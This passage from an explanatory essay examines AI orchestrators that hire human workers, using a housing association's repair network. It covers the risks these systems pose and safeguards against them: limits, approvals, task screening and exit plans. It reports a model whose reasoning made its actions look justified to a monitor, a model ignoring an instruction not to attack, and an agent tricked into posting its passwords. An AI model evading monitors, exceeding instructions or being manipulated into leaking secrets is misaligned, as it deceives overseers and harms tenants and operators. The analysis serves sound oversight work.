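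A model's bad reasoning can also mislead software that monitors it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. A manager who reads an orchestrator's explanations could make the same mistake. The manager should look for the tenant's message before accepting a claim that the tenant agreed.

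Harmful behaviour that a single operator rarely sees can still happen often across many operators. If an orchestrator exceeded its instructions in a harmful way once in every 100,000 hires, an operator that hires for 12,000 repairs a year would see this about once every eight years and might reasonably think it never happens. Across 1,000 such operators, it would happen about 120 times a year. The 1 in 100,000 rate is invented, and nobody has yet measured the real one.

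METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has assessed the risk of much greater harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or to training that made the models trustworthy, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

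Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review's conclusion is about catastrophes, so it could hold even if an orchestrator occasionally lied to an engineer. It also becomes less reassuring as the models improve, and being able to hire people adds to what a model can do.

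The argument gives a convincing reason to restrict what orchestrators can do without approval. It gives much less reason to expect that they will start hiring people for projects of their own, because most of the evidence is about models that go too far in doing what someone asked. No source discussed here shows an AI system hiring people for a seriously harmful purpose that nobody had approved.

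### Depending on a network nobody else can run

A company can also lose control through an arrangement that works well. Suppose the housing association employed four dispatchers before it signed up with the operator, and after two good years it employs only one. The operator has the engineers' phone numbers, and the orchestrator has the notes on where the stopcocks are. If the operator then goes bankrupt in January, the association could be left to arrange repairs with one dispatcher and without those numbers or notes.

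The association needs about 46 repairs arranged every working day. If its remaining dispatcher can arrange only 12, the backlog grows by about 34 a day and passes 1,000 after six weeks. The association had the right to end the contract at any time, but for most of those two years, doing so would have left tenants without needed repairs. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and a termination clause can be just as misleading.

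Dependence also makes it harder to correct errors that don't cause a collapse. If nobody at the association remembers how long a boiler repair should take, nobody will notice that the orchestrator has started allowing 40 minutes instead of 60. The association may also struggle to negotiate price or safety with an operator it can't leave.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and all of these people can withhold their cooperation. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition could push each company or country to keep replacing people even if most people dislike the result,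 and changes in the economy, politics and culture could reinforce each other. On this account, people could permanently lose most of their influence even if no AI system rebelled or deceived anyone.

AI hiring fits this argument only partly. A repair network still needs engineers, who can refuse jobs or leave, so they keep some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. But the software takes over the coordination, and two hundred engineers who have never met and each deal only with an orchestrator may find it hard to use that power together.

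In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead predict that AI will spread slowly through the economy, and that more and more human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI systems and supervising them. They also expect markets to favour well-controlled systems, because badly controlled ones make too many costly errors to be good business.

That is a good reply for errors that the company notices and pays for. An operator will soon fix an orchestrator that books engineers for the wrong day. The reply is weaker when someone else bears the loss, as tenants do when a contractor has no insurance. It also doesn't address the association's problem, which arose because the system worked well enough that keeping dispatchers seemed wasteful.

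The danger to a single company is familiar and manageable. Firms already depend on suppliers of software and electricity, and a housing association that plans ahead can change operators. The argument that whole societies could lose control is much more speculative, since it requires the same thing to happen in most institutions at once and to be irreversible. A repair network offers little evidence either way, though dismissing the last person who could do the work by hand is the kind of small step that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

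### Limits, approvals and taking the work back

Spending limits are easy to set and worth having, but they are less effective at limiting harm than at limiting spending. With a limit of $500 a day, an orchestrator can still hire 20 people at the RentAHuman median of $25, or 50 people at $10. An operator should therefore also limit how many people the orchestrator can hire and for what kinds of work. The spending limit should also cover the system's own running costs. Cass, for example, spent more than $100 on AI usage while trying and failing to buy 50 paperclips.

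These limits must be built into the payment and booking systems. If they exist only as instructions to the model, the model may ignore them, as Mythos 5 sometimes ignored the note telling it not to attack. Permissions that narrow at each hand-over, as in Google DeepMind's framework, would also reduce what an outsider could get by tricking the orchestrator. Fry's team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with a man called George. Human Resources Director reports that when George, who was really Fry, claimed that doing so was the only way to save the agent's memory, Cass gave him its passwords and then posted them publicly. An orchestrator reads messages from hundreds of contractors, any of whom could try something similar.

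Tasks that are hard to reverse, such as entering an occupied home without the tenant present or disconnecting a gas supply, should require a person's approval. That person needs to see the whole job, because each request may look sensible on its own even when the overall plan does not.

Approval doesn't stop a person who uses an orchestrator to cause harm, because that person would approve every task, so the marketplace has to check tasks itself. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend screening tasks with rules like theirs, limiting how fast an account can post, and requiring human approval for tasks that involve many workers or fall into risky categories. The workload seems manageable. If the rules had flagged the same 17% of the 11,300 tasks active on RentAHuman in March, staff would have had about 1,900 to review, which would take roughly 160 hours at five minutes each.

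But Mehta and Deshkumar accept that a careful customer could reword a task to avoid the rules. More importantly, screening tasks one at a time can't detect a harmful project whose parts are all harmless. To detect one, a marketplace would have to compare the tasks a customer posts over weeks, and it would still miss a customer who used several accounts or sites. Comparing more tasks also means keeping more data about honest customers. Screening is likely to stop crude abuse, which is most of what the study found, but much less likely to stop a patient, well-organised customer.

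Workers could do some of the checking themselves if they knew more. Mehta and Deshkumar would require marketplaces to label automated posts accurately and show whether a task arrived through the website or a programmatic channel. That would correct a label that was plainly unreliable, but workers who know that software posted a task still don't know what the task is for. It would be more useful to give them the name of the company behind the task, the task's stated purpose and a phone number that a person answers. A dishonest customer can lie about the purpose, but the lie would be evidence later. An honest customer may have a good reason for confidentiality, such as checking a shop's service without warning the staff, so the marketplace could hold those details without showing them to the worker.

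The association also needs a tested way to take the work back, because none of these measures would help when its operator goes bankrupt. The EU's rules on digital resilience already require banks and other financial firms to have and test exit plans for suppliers of important computing services. A landlord could do the same voluntarily by keeping its own up-to-date copy of the open jobs, the engineers' contact details and the certificate dates, and by arranging a day's repairs without the orchestrator once a quarter.

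The first attempt would probably go badly, so it is better made on a quiet day in June. It would show how many people the association has to keep, and whether the engineers answer when somebody other than the orchestrator calls. They also need to answer in an emergency, because switching off an orchestrator stops it from hiring anyone else but doesn't recall the engineers it has already sent. Someone has to be able to phone them before they start work.
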